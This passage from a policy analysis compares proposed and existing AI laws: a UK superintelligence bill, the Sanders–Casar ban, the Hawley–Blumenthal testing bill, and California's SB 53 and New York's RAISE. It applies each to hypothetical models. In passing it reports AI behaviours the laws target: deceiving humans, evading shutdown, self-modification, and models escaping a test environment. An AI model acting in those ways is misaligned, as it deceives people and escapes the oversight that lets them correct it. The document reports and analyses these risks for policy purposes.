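A regulator can't determine by testing whether a system could defeat the army, because the only conclusive test would be to let it try. A simulation shows only what the system did against a simulated army on one occasion, and a failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools. The answer also depends on things outside the model, such as how many copies are running, how much money they control and how well Britain protects its computers. Under a literal reading, a model could therefore stop counting as superintelligent after the government updated its software, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

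### Precursors as the supporters' answer

The drafters' solution is to regulate the steps towards superintelligence, which the bill calls precursors, so that officials don't have to wait until they can classify the finished system. The draft has three kinds:

- resources, which must include compute;
- skills, namely breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology;
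- "accelerants", meaning research goals that would bring superintelligence closer, which must include automating AI research itself.

The home secretary would designate large compute suppliers, such as data centre companies. Each would have to keep a register of its customers, how much compute they used and for what purpose, and report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. The draft sets no compute threshold. The register would at least give officials a way to check what developers say about their training, which Ansari found no government could do independently.

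A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human control over the main steps. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against "material improvements" in these skills, including filtering their training data. If a developer's work led to such an improvement, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped or taken more care. Individuals could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

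This replaces the question of whether a model could overthrow the state, which the AI Security Institute can't answer, with the answerable question of whether the model is better at hacking than an earlier one.

The draft doesn't specify which earlier system a new one should be compared with. It refers to a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity", but a newly trained model has no previous capacity. If the comparison is with the developer's last model, the draft could restrict a small company that was merely catching up with its competitors. If it is with the best model in the world, a developer could go on making very dangerous models as long as someone else had made one first.

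The draft also creates a problem for defensive work. Trying to improve one of the listed skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm that trains an agent to break into its clients' systems with their permission also makes the agent better at breaking in without permission. The draft requires the burden of precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but this limit doesn't apply to the main offence.

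The most practical provision may be the emergency direction. If the home secretary reasonably believed that a precursor skill had reached or was approaching a level that threatened national security, they could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order. They could do this even if the developer had broken no rule. This is close to the power to halt unsafe development that the House of Commons business committee found missing, and the home secretary could use it without proving that a system is superintelligent.

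Much of the bill would still depend on regulations. Unlike the 2022 version of Canada's AIDA, the draft specifies what the main regulations must contain. But it sets no deadline for making them, so a government that had opposed the bill could delay them.

### The hypothetical model in Britain

The bill would not cover the hypothetical developer during its three months of internal use, because an offence requires a substantial part of the work to be done in the United Kingdom. Selling access to British customers from American servers might not meet that requirement either. EU law is stronger here because it applies as soon as the developer sells in Europe.

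If the developer spent those three months in London, it would face stricter rules under the bill than under any law now in force. The developer's staff use the model to help with AI research. If the model chose experiments or designed training methods that nobody had approved in advance, the company could be committing the offence of automating AI research, which carries the same penalties as building superintelligence. It could avoid this by having a person approve each important stage. The draft doesn't specify how carefully that person must review the work, so a quick approval of each experiment might be enough, although under the draft's rules on skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count.

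The agent that looks for weaknesses in a power company's software probably has the hacking skill if it can break in after the customer has done little more than name the target. The small open-weight model's size would not exempt it, because coverage depends on how well it can do the listed things. Its developer could breach the rules by ignoring the precautions and publishing it from London, but not by publishing the same file from San Francisco, even though British users could download it either way.

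### More than 70 supporters, and a government refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, which is important because the bill can't reach developers abroad. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules for the most powerful AI, a broader position than support for his bill.

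The government said the bill was not the right approach. Its reasons go back at least to November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd answered a question about superintelligence in the House of Lords. She said that there is considerable uncertainty about such systems, that ministers must take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

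Members of the House of Lords had already proposed narrower amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers shut down, as a last resort, data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services. The Cabinet Office rejected these too, according to Mondaq, because Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and people could still develop or misuse the same systems elsewhere. This is true of systems running abroad, but it is a weak reason for having no power over systems running in Britain.

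The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. Apparently no debate took place. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a later debate, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first of its kind. Missing the November debate would be normal for a backbencher's bill without government support, because the Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for such bills and most of them run out of time. The bill has not become law and has little chance of doing so in this form.

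On 30 November, Burnham warned of a tipping point, and 10 Downing Street quotes him on AI systems that could build themselves without human control. The draft bill's clause on automated research addresses much the same concern. His plan for an international agreement is also compatible with the bill, which would require the home secretary to seek a treaty.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered much of what companies already sell. The later press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders,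 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead required the AI to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

The new wording is better, but neither the release nor the summary explains whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, or how to count domains, such as whether programming is one domain or twenty. As with Sobel's definition, nobody can safely check in advance whether a system meets the alternative test, which is about disempowering humanity.

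The sponsors again rely on warning signs, as their bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify their own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

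Testers can look for all of these, but the bill also needs to set a threshold for each. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably means something more serious, which officials would have to define.

The temporary pause has a much clearer trigger. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Read strictly, this rule would stop a developer from fixing a safety problem in a product already on sale, which the sponsors probably don't want.

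After the pause, developers would submit plans before they started work and get approval before deployment. The department could order a dangerous system disabled or disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to operate.

The hypothetical developer couldn't start training its large model if the pause began first. If the model was already finished, the developer couldn't improve or release it. It is less clear whether staff could keep using the finished model internally to write code, though using it for AI research might count as recursive self-improvement. The pause wouldn't cover the small model, which is at 48% of the threshold, but the ban on precursor characteristics might, since that ban doesn't seem to depend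 on compute.

Casar mainly argued that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. Some people in the industry replied that a pause in one country makes no sense without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also wants action on superintelligence, gave the sponsors credit but preferred "a more measured approach". But Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke in a personal capacity, among the bill's supporters.

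President Trump firmly opposes banning superintelligence. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations the day before the bill appeared, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said that federal documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If officials do this, the government will use the same term for the technology the bill would ban and for ordinary AI such as spam filters.

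Both versions of the bill are still in committee. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to make the ban a priority on its first day. But every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could still veto it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

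Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more modest bill a year earlier. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, which is not far below the estimated $420 million cost of training the large hypothetical model.

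The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. An AI that "can easily be modified" to have these characteristics also qualifies. The words "easily", "most" and "potentially" would be very hard to apply in a criminal trial, but their vagueness matters little here because no ban or penalty depends on them. The department only has to study how close systems are to superintelligence and suggest what Congress could do about it, including nationalisation.

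The same goes for the very broad definition of loss of control, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. The definition is tolerable as a list of things for testers to look for, and it would easily include OpenAI's models getting out of their test environment in July.

The bill doesn't let the department block a system because of its test results. A developer has to submit to testing and provide what the department requests, but it doesn't have to pass. If the tests showed that the hypothetical agent could take down a power grid, the developer would receive a report with recommendations and could apparently deploy the agent immediately. The bill is meant to collect evidence first, and within 360 days the department would recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licences.

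The bill handles development and open weights better than most. It counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run, so the department could request information during the three months of internal use. It counts a model as a system even without an interface, and an open-source release as deployment. But the small model reaches less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the bill doesn't cover it, and the energy secretary could add it only if Congress approved a new definition by joint resolution.

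*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small issues. The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to committee on the day the senators introduced it. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a much larger bill that includes a similar Energy Department programme. The programme might be easier to pass as part of that bill.

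### How each trigger applies to the two models

| Proposal or law | Main trigger | Large model (3×10^26) | Small open-weight model (4.8×10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel bill, in ControlAI's draft | Power to defeat British authorities; precursor skills; automated AI research | Unclear as superintelligence; probably has a precursor skill; outside the bill if the work is done abroad | Depends on its skills, not its size |
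| Sanders–Casar | Exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity; precursor characteristics; 10^25 for the pause | In the pause; probably banned as a precursor | Outside the pause; banned if it has a precursor characteristic |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | More than 10^26 | Compulsory testing | Nothing |
| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 10^26, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Covered | Nothing |

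The two bans can cover small but dangerous models that the laws based on compute miss. But a developer can quickly work out whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, while it might argue for years about whether it has made a "material improvement" in manipulation. This difference matters more when the penalty is prison than when the law only requires paperwork. None of the three bills quite combines the two approaches by using compute to decide who is tested and the test results to decide what happens next.

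Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This approach suits the hypothetical agent, which runs on its developer's servers, but it would do nothing about the small model once people had downloaded it.

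### What witnesses have told Congress

Witnesses have repeatedly urged Congress to rely on existing law. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Senate judiciary subcommittee to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In May 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued more broadly to a House subcommittee that civil rights law, consumer protection law and the courts' liability rules already apply to AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would mostly hurt small companies.

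Other witnesses wanted special duties for the most capable models. At the same hearing as Montgomery, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the subcommittee to require testing and auditing of powerful new models, and Yoshua Bengio also called for regulation. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership, though by September 2026 the Associated Press counted him among the industry leaders calling for more oversight.

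Thierer and Montgomery's argument is strong for the hypothetical employer who ranks job applicants, because American law already forbids discrimination in hiring whatever tool the employer uses. It is weaker for the test incidents of summer 2026, because computer crime law and negligence claims apply only after a break-in and don't require anyone to check beforehand that a test environment is properly closed. The California and New York legislatures had already decided that existing law wasn't enough.

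### SB 53, RAISE and federal preemption

California's SB 53 has much the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act. It applies only to developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and designed for general output so that people can adapt them to many tasks. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained or started to train such a model above the compute threshold. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with the full set of duties, if it and its affiliates also exceed the revenue threshold.

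The hypothetical developer is therefore covered from the start of its large training run, before it knows what the model can do. The tests are easy to apply, but neither the small model nor a model built only for writing malware would meet them, and California cannot designate exceptions. State officials must review the definitions every year from 2027, but changing them requires a new law.

Congress could override these state laws. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption, and Congress can block state rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI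 development. An executive order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, and the law is still in force.

The effect of any preemption clause would depend heavily on its wording. A clause covering AI development would directly affect SB 53 and RAISE, which regulate development, but might leave state rules on hiring software in place. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause, so its tests would apply in addition to the state duties.

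The effect of preempting state laws would also depend on what the federal government put in their place. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. If Congress preempted the state laws and left only that process, the hypothetical developer would no longer have to tell California about the risks of its internal model, and the federal government would see the model before release only if the developer chose to share it.
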